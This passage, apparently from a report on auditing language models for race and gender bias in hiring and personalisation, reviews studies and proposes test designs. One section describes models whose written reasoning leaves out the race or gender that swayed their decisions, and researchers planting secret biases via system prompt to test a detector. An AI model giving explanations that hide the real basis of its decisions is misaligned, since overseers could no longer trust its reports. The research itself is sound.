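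Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women. GPT-4o favoured women by 3.8 points even with the bare prompt, and Meta's text raised the gap to 6.1 points.

Four models with downloadable weights also favoured Black applicants once the prompt included Meta's text, but by very different amounts. The gap in interview rates averaged 11.6 points in Mistral Small 24B, 10.3 in Gemma-3 12B, 3.9 in Gemma-3 27B and 2.1 in Gemma-2 27B. The paper's headline result, a difference of up to 12%, comes from Mistral's figure.

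Acceptance rates may partly explain these results. With the bare prompt, the models accepted at least three quarters of applicants, so few applicants were near the decision boundary. Meta's text made every model stricter. Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40% and Gemma-3 12B's from 86% to 54%, and these two models had the largest gaps. Reasoning made the commercial models more lenient again, and the selectivity rule made them stricter.

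Meta's text seems to have made Gemini more responsive to the applicant's name, as well as stricter. With that text and yes-or-no answers, a Black name multiplied the odds of an interview by about 1.4. By a rough calculation, the same multiplier would have produced a gap of about 5 percentage points with the bare prompt, where Gemini accepted 80% of applicants. That is ten times the gap measured.

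Strictness also affects how serious a gap looks. With the selectivity rule and the assumption check, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black applicants and 6.3% of White applicants. This 6.3-point gap is smaller than several in the table, but the impact ratio is 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold.

### The wording of the anti-bias instruction

Averaging over the four instructions hides large differences between them. With Meta's text and yes-or-no answers, the racial gaps were as follows:

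| Instruction | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Two-way warning | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Assumption check | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Neutrality statement | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 13.0 |

No instruction worked best for every model. Under the legal reminder, GPT-4o had its smallest gap and Claude had its largest. The ranking of instructions also changed with the configuration, even for the same model. Gemini's gap under the two-way warning was 10.8 points here, but 3.2 points with reasoning and the selectivity rule, which was its smallest gap in that configuration.

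Some of these differences may be due to chance. Each figure comes from about 220 to 240 pairs. If the decision flipped in 12% of them, each gap has a standard error of about 2 points, and two gaps would have to differ by roughly 6 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The differences for GPT-4o and Mistral are larger than that, but Claude's are not. The error bars on the averages are probably too narrow, because the researchers calculated them as if they had tested the four instructions on separate résumés.

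Every run contained an anti-bias instruction, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the instructions helped. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared results with and without such an instruction. The researchers converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format, put twelve male and twelve female first names on each, and had five models score them in Japanese from 1 to 10. Without an instruction, résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The researchers then told the models to disregard the name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name.

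The instruction did not meaningfully reduce the preference for women overall. The preference weakened somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but remained significant in all three. In Llama 3.3 70B, the preference was significant only with the instruction. Removing the name from the prompt eliminated nearly all of the gap, though GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests.

Anti-bias instructions have also failed outside hiring. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt told two models not to penalise grammar, spelling or informal language when grading student work, and both still did. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) examined the reasons that four models gave in mortgage decisions. Without an anti-bias instruction, Llama 3.1 8B cited credit history equally often whatever the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood. When the prompt told it to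 disregard neighbourhood demographics, it cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of 15 comparisons. In Illinois, for example, it cited credit history in 56.8% of cases for Asian neighbourhoods, against 44.3% for the comparison group. An instruction can therefore introduce a difference, perhaps by drawing the model's attention to the characteristic it is supposed to ignore.

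### The content of the company text

Meta's careers page mentions people from all backgrounds and the need for many different voices. A model might reasonably read this as a request to favour underrepresented applicants. To check this, Karvonen and Marks deleted the whole section on accessibility and engagement, which held most of this language, and repeated the test on the three commercial models. The gaps stayed about the same size.

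This makes the diversity section an unlikely cause, but the real one is still unknown. The remaining text still had mottos such as "Serve everyone". The researchers also tried text from General Motors and Palantir, and gaps again favoured Black and female applicants, but both companies' pages also mention diverse views or backgrounds. No run replaced the culture text with neutral material of the same length, so the cause could be the company's name, the values it describes or the longer prompt. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the prompt named a real company, the job title and the location but had no culture text, and the racial gap was about 3 points at most. Naming an employer may therefore have little effect on the racial gap by itself, although that audit tested mostly different models.

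The job posting is another part of the prompt that employers write. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varies the wording of postings, for example between assertive and communal words, and reports that a posting's style can trigger gender and racial bias. A vendor that tests its product with one sample posting could miss this bias.

Company text can also produce a gap when the résumé has no name. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added one line about membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either a historically Black one (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one of similar standing in the same region (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's text in the prompt, the four downloadable models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 2.4 to 7.6 points on average. A college can indicate more about an applicant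 than race, and the test used only two colleges per group. However, the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers edited the models' internal representation of race, which suggests race was the main reason.

### Explanations that leave out race and gender

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that its decisions are biased. In the configurations where gaps were significant, Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of race or gender with either method.

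The researchers then tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its built-in reasoning, which is learned in training and runs longer than the one or two sentences in the main test. They loosened the selectivity rule to 20 interviews for 200 applications, and Claude accepted 39% of applicants. It interviewed Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male ones. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and the reasoning never acknowledged either in these cases.

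In one example, the applicant had a long IT career in the military. Claude gave the applicant an interview under the name "Tamika Williams", treating her skills as transferable and overlooking the résumé's format. It rejected the same applicant under the name "Todd Baker", and its reasons included the government background and the outdated format. Each explanation is plausible alone, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing the two.

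Some of the 63 decisions may have flipped at random, in which case the reasoning correctly left out race and gender. But random flips don't favour one group, so they cannot explain a 10-point gap. The result doesn't show that Claude deliberately hid its reasons, because a model can form a preference without putting it into words and then write a justification that fits.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found that models differ in this respect. They used the résumé data from Karvonen and Marks to test seven models, all of which reasoned before answering. A language model proposed attributes that might matter, such as gender or fluency in Spanish, and rewrote each résumé with and without them. The researchers counted an attribute as an unstated bias if it changed decisions significantly and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the résumé pairs where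 the decision changed. To check the method, they planted secret biases in one model through its system prompt, and the method detected 85% of them.

Five of the seven models had an unstated bias towards women and five had one towards Black-sounding names, mostly of 3 to 5 points. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute unusually often, in 67.5% of its ordinary responses compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But mentioning an attribute is poor evidence that it influenced the decision. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Testers should therefore measure stated reasons as an outcome and look for bias in the decisions themselves.

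### A hiring audit with stable gaps

The teacher-hiring study behind the Wharton summary discussed earlier, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), found similar small gaps in several variations of the experiment. This seems to contradict the idea that gaps depend heavily on the prompt.

Gaebler and colleagues obtained 801 real applications from a large school district in Texas, each with a résumé and a recorded interview, which they transcribed. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Their prompt contained a detailed description of a teacher's duties and instructions to write a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, then give ratings from 1 to 5 for professionalism, experience, fit and whether to hire.

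In tests reported in their supplement, Gaebler and colleagues next varied the prompt for one model, GPT-3.5. They reworded it four times by translating it into another language and back, left out the written summary, removed the interview transcripts, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. In another version, they told the model to follow federal guidelines against employment discrimination. The gaps changed only modestly, often by no more than estimation error would explain.

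Several differences between the two studies could account for the contrast:

| Feature | Gaebler and colleagues | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Written summary and ratings from 1 to 5 | Yes or no, with or without short reasoning |
| Materials | Detailed job description, résumé and interview | Résumé and a few words about the job |
| Models given varied prompts | GPT-3.5 only | Eight models, mostly newer |
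| Change of context | One named employer replaced by another | Several paragraphs of company text added |

The size of the prompt change may matter most. The teacher-hiring prompt was realistic from the start, so no version resembled the bare prompt in which Karvonen and Marks found almost no racial gap. Swapping one district's name for another is a much smaller change than adding a careers page. The materials probably contribute too, because a model given an interview and a list of duties has more relevant information than one given only the fact that the job is a mid-level IT role. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge the lack of detailed job descriptions as a limitation. The written summary is a less likely explanation, since removing it made little difference. But nobody has varied all these features in one experiment.

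The studies agree more than their main findings suggest. When Gaebler and colleagues converted ratings into hiring decisions, the gaps were a few percentage points and were largest at the highest cut-off, much as the selectivity rule widened gaps in the other study. Their version with the federal guidelines is another case in which an anti-bias instruction failed to remove a gap.

Gao and colleagues' audit gives another reason not to generalise too far from this stability. In the teacher-hiring study, GPT-3.5 rated minority applicants higher, while in Gao's audit GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but their tasks and prompts also differed, so the direction of the bias could depend on the configuration even for one model. Results that hold when a prompt is reworded can still change when a different prompt is used for the same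 kind of decision.

### The direction of the gaps

Critics may object that these gaps are not a failure. A developer has more to fear from a news story about discrimination against Black applicants than from a small preference for them, so it may have accepted or even wanted that preference as a safety margin. The anti-bias instruction would then conflict with a preference that training was meant to produce.

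The direction of the gaps is compatible with this. Wang and colleagues found that post-training strengthened preferences for women and Black applicants, and Gaebler and colleagues also suspect that post-training caused the gaps they found. However, developers may not have intended these effects. Training against one bias can overcorrect or reward a writing style that brings other attitudes with it. The post-trained models in Wang's study disfavoured disabled applicants on average, which a developer trying to avoid bad publicity probably would not have chosen.

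The small racial gap with the bare prompt adds only weak evidence against a deliberate preference, because most applicants passed and a preference had few chances to affect the results. The direction of the bias isn't universal either. In an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage.

The two-way warning explicitly forbids favouring disadvantaged groups, but with Meta's text the commercial models still favoured Black applicants by 7 to 11 points. Employers who relied on that warning would not get the decisions they wanted. None of these studies can show what a developer intended, but a deployer doesn't need to know that.

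### Evidence from newer models

Arcuschin and colleagues came closest to a replication and found smaller gaps in the same direction. Their study isn't fully independent, since it reused the résumés and four of the models. It also didn't compare company texts or selectivity rules.

Among models released in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured women in the Japanese study, while GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap on race or gender in the audit by Gao and colleagues. The GPT-5.4-mini result comes from a short prompt with yes-or-no answers. The earlier models passed this kind of test on race until the researchers added company text, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5.4-mini would behave in an employer's actual configuration.

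Other recent evidence suggests that gaps often don't appear in simple tests. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) covered hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), and switching between rating and ranking had effects about as large as the demographic ones. The study was well designed, because the researchers fixed the comparisons in advance and could detect hiring gaps of about half a percentage point. But none of these studies repeats the combination of careers-page text and a selectivity rule on a model from 2026, so it is unclear whether newer models are less sensitive to it.

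### Choosing which instructions to vary

A test should start with the exact prompt of the deployed product, including everything the employer adds. If a vendor serves 50 employers, each with its own company text, it has 50 configurations, and results from one may not hold for the rest. The vendor can test a sample of real texts that differ in length, industry and tone.

Testers should try every combination of company text and selectivity, because the effect of one may depend on the other. Four versions of the company text (none, name and location only, the full text, and neutral text of the same length) and three levels of selectivity would give twelve configurations. Testers can then change the role and the anti-bias wording one at a time, starting from the deployed version. The role matters because changing it from recruiter to senior HR expert widened the gender gap in some of the models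 that Keita and colleagues tested and narrowed it in others. Testers also need one run without the anti-bias instruction and one with a paraphrase of it. With one alternative role, that adds three configurations, for a total of 15.

Comparing two gaps takes about twice as many pairs per configuration as measuring one gap with the same precision. To detect a difference of 5 points at a flip rate of 12%, the tester needs roughly

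n ≈ 7.84 × 2 × 0.12 / 0.05² ≈ 750 pairs per configuration

or about 22,500 model calls in total. This assumes independent pairs and allows for a single comparison, so a tester who wants to compare all 15 configurations with each other needs more.

The results should list the acceptance rate next to each gap. If a new company text widens the gap and halves the acceptance rate, the tester can adjust the selectivity rule until the acceptance rate returns to its old level, then measure the gap again. If the gap persists, the text probably changed how the model treats the groups. If it disappears, the text's main effect was probably to make the model stricter.

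## Testing what the model is told about the person

In the system prompt experiments, the model's only information about a person came from a résumé. In many products, the model also has information about the user, which can reach it in four ways. The deployer can put a profile in the system prompt, such as one from an account page. Users can describe themselves in a message, as in "I am a nurse". A memory feature can save details from earlier conversations and add them to later ones, either in full or by searching for those that match the current request. The model may also infer something about users from their spelling, dialect or choice of topic.

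These features were already common in 2024. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reported that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, and that the name was the most common item in its memory.

What a model is told about one person can affect someone else. A person who asks a chatbot for career advice is both the person described and the person affected. In a hiring tool, however, the user is a recruiter, and what the tool has stored about the recruiter can change the outcome for applicants.

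### The same identity in two places

Neumann and colleagues tested whether it matters where information about the user appears. They used 50 descriptors, such as "Christian", "socialist" and "union leader", and six commercial models, a larger and a smaller one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of the five conditions, one gave the model no information about the user. Two stated the user's identity, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The other two only hinted at it in one of those places, through a preference, a habit and a value. The hints for a Christian were choir performances, church volunteering and Christmas.

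Each model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences, or 2,500 descriptions per placement. A classifier scored how negative each description was. If s(i, j) is the score when the model describes group j to audience i, the *bias range* for group j is

B(j) = highest s(i, j) over all audiences − lowest s(i, j) over all audiences

The average of B(j) over the 50 groups is the bias for that placement. With stated identities, it differed between the system prompt and the user's message as follows:

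| Model | System prompt minus user's message |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.003 |

Each company's larger model had the larger difference, and GPT-4o-mini had almost none. With hints, the difference shrank to 0.166 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.042 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

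Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions of centrists illustrate what a high range means. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. For a socialist, it wrote that centrists help to preserve inequality. When the users stated their politics in a message instead, both got nearly the same neutral description.

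The bias range is a crude measure because it depends on only the two most extreme of 50 scores. If random variation alone gave the scores a standard deviation of 0.05, the range would average about 0.22. Subtracting one placement's range from the other's removes this effect only if both placements are equally noisy. The range also can't show which audiences got the harsher text.

In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as loans, housing vouchers and organ transplants. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with *Kendall's tau*. For every pair of cases, one checks whether two rankings put them in the same order. Four cases make six pairs, so without ties

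τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for a complete reversal. In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt described the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Only B and C changed places, so five of the six pairs kept their order and τ = (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. In the system prompt version, the model ranked a patient with a long wait above one with an excellent organ match. It also answered in slang only in that version.

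In five of the six models, stating the user's identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the version without user information than stating it in the user's message did. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception. When the identity was only hinted at, the larger models' rankings moved further if the hints were in the user's message.

The researchers call this allocative bias, but the four cases had no group labels, so a changed order did not disadvantage any group. The experiment measures how strongly irrelevant information about the user affects a decision about other people. Each model ranked the cases only once without user information, so there is no estimate of how much the order changes by chance.

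### Separating placement from wording

The two placements also differed in wording. In the system prompt version, the prompt described the user as a Christian and instructed the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". In the other version, the system prompt contained only the standard line about being a helpful assistant, and the user wrote "I am a Christian". A model that follows its instructions should adapt more to the first wording, wherever it appears.

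Four versions would separate the two influences. The letters stand for the bias range in each:

| | Identity only | Identity and instruction to stay true to it |
|---|---|---|
| In the system prompt | a | b |
| In the user's message | c | d |

The effect of placement is the average of a − c and b − d, and the effect of the instruction is the average of b − a and d − c. Neumann and colleagues compared b with c, and b − c is the sum of the two effects. The 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore come from placement alone, the instruction alone, or both. All four versions should include the line about being a helpful assistant and give the identity in the same words, such as "About the user: Christian."

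Some outputs suggest that the instruction mattered. The smaller Claude and Gemini models sometimes role-played the identity, beginning with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition". Role-play can also shift a model's political answers. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* gives another reason to control the perspective. Assertive wording in a job posting lowered the scores that models gave women when the models played the recruiter, but the effect disappeared when they played the job-seeker.

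The study shows that a deployer who adds a profile with such an instruction can get much more one-sided text than a user's own statement would produce, but it doesn't show whether the deployer should move the profile or delete the instruction.

### Names in real conversations

OpenAI's earlier study ran into a similar problem with two of its own features. Eloundou and colleagues had six models give new answers to 1.1 million opening messages that ChatGPT subscribers had sent up to January 2024, using different stored names. The names suggested a gender and, in part of the study, one of four racial groups. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers without being shown which name had received which answer. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and in which direction. The researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that went against the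 stereotype from the rate that fitted it, so random differences should cancel out.

For random chats, the net rate was below 0.1% in every model. It was highest in open-ended tasks. In story writing it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5-turbo, while the other models stayed below 1% in every task. Answers to men and women did not differ significantly in quality. After reinforcement learning, a late stage of post-training, the rates were 8% to 37% of what they had been before it, whereas Wang and colleagues found that hiring biases grew in post-training.

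The results for gender are the most reliable, since GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 with those of human raters. For comparisons between Hispanic and White names, the correlation was 0.34.

Names stored in Memory produced about twice the stereotype rate of names in Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. ChatGPT added text around that profile telling the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and should be acknowledged only when directly related to the request. This may explain the lower rate. The researchers published the text but said the developer interface couldn't exactly reproduce Memory, so an outside tester would have to use ChatGPT itself.

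A name is also a weak cue, and replaying only the first message leaves out any longer history. Later studies have used richer profiles, tasks with a correct answer, and records of a user's past choices.

### Stored profiles and questions with a correct answer

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a published test of emotional understanding. One question asks what Kevin most likely feels when he unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the answer is joy, whoever is asking. The models' memory contained a profile of the user. The researchers wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of 30 profiles, such as a historian with an endowed chair at an elite university and one teaching at three community colleges to make ends meet. They removed nine of the 42 questions because human annotators thought that the answer might reasonably depend on the person. The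 table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models:

| Model | No memory | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Six models did significantly better for advantaged users, by 1.3 to 5.2 percentage points. Qwen2.5 7B did 6.9 points better for disadvantaged users. With 33 questions left, each question is worth about 3 points, so most of these gaps amount to one or two questions.

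The drop from the first column to the other two is often larger, but it may have little to do with who the user is. When Fang and colleagues put an unrelated conversation before each question, accuracy fell from 69% to 44% in Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 64% to 44% in GPT-OSS 20B. Any extra text may lower a model's accuracy, so a test of memory needs a control with neutral memories of similar length.

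Both kinds of user had a profile, so extra text can't easily explain the gap between them. The profiles' length and tone didn't explain it either in the models the researchers checked. But the two kinds of profile differ in occupation, wealth, family and often race, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. A further experiment crossed age, gender, religion and race in 81 short profiles. The effects were mostly small and varied in direction. Mistral Large 2 was 6.1 points less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave non-binary users slightly better answers, and Qwen3 4B gave them slightly worse ones.

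For one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, much of the apparent bias came from questions where a different answer might have been justified. Its gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users was 4.8 points on all 42 questions, but 1.3 points on the 33 left after those questions were removed.

The researchers also compared two ways of delivering the profile, apparently on the full set of questions. Llama 4 Maverick's gap was 6.7 points with the whole profile in the system prompt and 3.7 points with only the three most relevant sentences retrieved for each question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap fell less, from 4.8 to 4.0 points.

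### Memory in recruiting assistants

In hiring, the memory may describe the recruiter's habits. *From Personalization to Prejudice* (Gharat, Agrawal and Patro, 2025) simulated an assistant that searches a pool of real biographies for 20 candidates and then has GPT-4.1 re-rank them. Its memory recorded whom the recruiter had shortlisted before. The study measured each gender's share of attention. A candidate's attention falls with rank, from 14% of the total at the top to 3% at the bottom.

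The table gives men's share after the search and after the re-ranking:

| Version of the assistant | Recruiter had chosen men | Recruiter had chosen women |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search, re-ranking with memory | 0.83, then 0.84 | 0.61, then 0.51 |
| Ten men and ten women, re-ranking with memory | 0.53, then 0.58 | 0.52, then 0.40 |
| Search and re-ranking with memory | 0.61, then 0.68 | 0.37, then 0.30 |
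| The same, with explicit gender words removed | 0.55, then 0.56 | 0.39, then 0.40 |

Men's share differed by 22 points between the two kinds of recruiter even in the plain search, which did not use memory. This is probably because the simulation based past choices on the gender mix of each occupation, so recruiters who had chosen men were more often filling jobs dominated by men. The second row largely avoids this problem because its lists began almost equal. Re-ranking then opened a gap of 18 points.

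Even that row has no control condition, because no version re-ranked the same list without memory. A stronger test would keep the vacancy and the candidates fixed and change only the gender of the people in the recruiter's record.

Removing names, pronouns and similar words from the biographies and the memory stopped the re-ranking from widening the gap, although words such as "actress" and "husband" remained and can still reveal gender. The assistant's intermediate texts are also worth reading, because 60.5% of the search instructions it wrote for itself mentioned a gender preference. A tester who saw only the recruiter's request and the final list would miss these mentions.

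*Memories that Discriminate* likewise reports that bias passes through several steps of a hiring agent with memory, and proposes adding fairness instructions while the agent works. Memory can also store a user's opinions about groups. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) describes a second model that checks each retrieved memory and attaches warnings, for example to a claim that older people learn less well.

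### A test with four placements

Suppose a job site runs a career adviser, and the outcome is whether it encourages the user to apply for a management post. The tester sends the same request with the personal information in four places:

| Placement | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Absent | The request alone |
| Profile | One line about the user in the system prompt, then the request |
| Message | The same line at the start of the user's message |
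| Memory | The same line, saved in an earlier session through the product's own memory feature |

In the last three placements, the line should have three versions, one for group A, one for group B and a neutral one of the same length, such as a preference for metric units. This makes ten conditions. Under the assumptions used earlier for system prompts, detecting a 5-point difference between two gaps takes about 750 requests, or 7,500 calls across the ten conditions. Refusals should be counted separately because a stated identity can trigger them.

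For example, the adviser might encourage 70% of users when it has no information about them, 66% with a neutral memory, 66% with a memory for group A and 60% with one for group B. The extra text lowers the rate by 4 points, and the gap between the groups is 6 points. If the gap is 1 point when the same line is in the message instead, putting it in memory adds 5 points to the gap.

The tester should then repeat this comparison with the product's real wording around the profile and the memory. The test should use the real memory feature rather than old conversations pasted into the prompt. *Recalling Too Well* found that models gave in to users' mistaken beliefs on scientific questions two to four times as often with three memory systems as with plain chat history.

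The requests should include some for which the information is irrelevant. People should decide which ones before the test begins, because models are poor at judging relevance. In one condition of *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), humans correctly ignored an irrelevant stored preference 86% of the time, while models did so 6% to 38% of the time, although the prompt told them to consider whether it applied. If the product can act for the user, those actions are outcomes too. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored traits such as impatience altered the actions of seven leading models in situations where the traits were irrelevant.

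If the memory condition shows no effect, the tester should check whether the product retrieved the information. The tester can log what reached the model or, if that is impossible, ask a question that the model can answer only from memory. If the product retrieves the information in 40% of requests and the gap is 5 points in those, the overall gap will be about 2 points. That is the gap in the current product, but it could grow toward 5 points if an update improves retrieval. Even retrieved information may have no effect. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and found that they could often state a preference but failed to act on it.

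Inference from writing style needs its own test because the cue is spread through the whole request. Eloundou and colleagues name this as a gap in their method. They cite a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered less accurately for users with weaker English or less education, but that study described the users in a profile, so it gives little evidence about the effect of how they write. To test style, one can rewrite each request in another dialect or with errors typical of language learners, have speakers confirm that the meaning is unchanged, and compare the effect with that of an ordinary paraphrase of similar size.

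## Testing the output format

An application can ask a model for the same judgement in several formats, and the format can reveal or hide an outcome gap. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) tested two formats on the same CVs. First, 22 models read a job description and two CVs from the same occupation, one under a woman's name and one under a man's, and chose the better candidate. They judged each pair twice, with the names swapped the second time. Across 70 occupations, the models chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9% of the time. When they instead rated each CV alone from 1 to 10, the average rating for CVs with women's names was higher by a negligible 0.09 standard deviations, and the difference was not significant in any single model.

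Rounding may explain part of the contrast. If a woman's name raises a CV's score by 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, rounding to a whole number will usually hide the difference, but the difference can still decide a choice between two nearly equal candidates. The CVs here were nearly equal because models had written them from similar prompts. The study used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even so, a vendor who tests with ratings but sells a tool that compares finalists could miss a gap of almost 14 percentage points.

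Each format has its own neutral result and its own source of error:

| Format | Result if group has no effect | Main difficulty for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Equal acceptance rates | If nearly everyone passes, no gap can appear |
| Score | Equal scores | Rounding hides small differences, and a cut-off can magnify them |
| Choice between two | Each group wins half the time | The order of the candidates affects the choice |
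| Ranking | Equal average ranks | The number of possible orders is very large |
| Rationale first | Equal decisions and similar wording | The rationale may change the decision |
| Extracted facts and a fixed rule | The same facts, so the same decision | Some of the "facts" are judgements |

### Résumés without names

Some employers remove names from résumés before screening. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tests how the remaining details affect a résumé's score. The researchers collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore, five for each of 20 occupations, and excluded any that required a particular language or ethnicity. A model wrote one résumé for each job, with small weaknesses so that the score could rise as well as fall. The researchers then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a man or a woman from one of four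 groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian). One version suggesting a Chinese man listed Mandarin, leading a robotics club and building computers. One suggesting an Indian woman listed Tamil, Bharatanatyam dance and sewing traditional outfits. Each job had five versions for each of the eight combinations, plus the résumé without the added section, which made 41 résumés per job and 4,100 in total.

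Models could identify the groups easily. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses members of a group or puts others into it. Scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. When Gemini 3 Flash was given only the languages, it scored about 0.97 or higher on ethnicity but 0.47 on gender. Adding activities raised the gender score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86, and hobbies to 0.98. The 32 professionals who tried the same task did about as well as the models.

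The experiment can't show that deleting languages from a résumé would hide ethnicity, because the researchers removed languages last, when no other cues were left. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested the other cues separately. They wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language, and varied a passage about community work and interests. Nine downloadable models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They were always correct when the cues were explicit, and with the faintest cues each model's accuracy fell between 8.6% and 69.0%. To hide ethnicity, an employer would therefore have to delete whole descriptive sentences, some of which may be evidence of useful skills.

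### Comparison and scoring in the Singapore study

Tan and colleagues then had 18 models judge the résumés in two formats. In the direct comparison, a model received a résumé with the added section alongside the one without it, in both orders, and answered "A", "B" or "Tie" each time. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. In the scoring format, the model rated each résumé separately from 1 to 100. A group's *top-score rate* is the share of jobs in which a résumé from that group got the highest score of the 41, including ties.

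For each model, the researchers calculated two measures:

disparity = highest group rate − lowest group rate

deviation from the ideal = |average rate − ideal rate| / ideal rate

The ideal is a win rate of 0.5 in the comparison and a top-score rate of 1 in scoring. The averages over the 18 models were as follows:

| Format | Disparity | Deviation from the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, verdict only | 0.065 | 0.201 |
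| Comparison, rationale first | 0.072 | 0.222 |
| Scoring, score only | 0.063 | 0.702 |
| Scoring, rationale first | 0.072 | 0.759 |

Scoring has a far stricter ideal than comparison, because all 41 résumés have to tie. The deviation more than triples from comparison to scoring, but this difference in ideals means that scoring doesn't necessarily discriminate three times as much. Suppose a model scores 40 résumés at 85 and one at 86, and the higher-scoring résumé comes from each group equally often. In every job, at least seven of the eight groups miss the top score, so the deviation is at least 0.875 even though the model favours no group. In the comparison, arbitrary preferences of this kind would cancel out and leave a deviation near zero.

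The comparison's deviation of 0.201 also has little to do with ethnicity. Without a rationale, résumés with the added section won about 63% of the time in the Chinese versions, 60% in the Caucasian, 59% in the Malay and 58% in the Indian. The 60% average alone gives a deviation of 0.2, so most of the deviation comes from the model preferring résumés with the section to the one without it.

Disparity is the more relevant measure, and it hardly differed between the formats. It is the difference between the highest and lowest of eight groups, so chance alone would make it positive. The models' broad agreement on the order of the groups is better evidence of bias. Chinese men usually came first, with an average rank of 1.32 out of eight in the comparison and 2.25 in scoring.

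Although the overall disparities were similar, the group at the greatest disadvantage also changed with the format. Indian candidates ranked lowest in the comparison, and Malay women ranked lowest in scoring. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups in scoring, but Malay and Indian women ranked above the men in their own groups in the comparison. An auditor who reported only the overall disparity would miss this reversal.

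Some of these preferences may reflect job skills, since a robotics club could matter to an employer. So Tan and colleagues ran a further test with four models in which they added only languages. The Chinese version still won most often in all four, and the gap between the best and worst group ranged from 0.8 percentage points in Mistral Small to 13.3 in GPT-5-mini. The job descriptions required no particular language, but Mandarin is widely useful in Singapore, so this test doesn't fully separate ethnicity from skill.

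### Allowing a tie

A comparison can also force a choice or allow a tie, and Chen and Xiao tested both. When they forbade ties, the selection-rate ratio relative to Anglo applicants was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models answered "tie" at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

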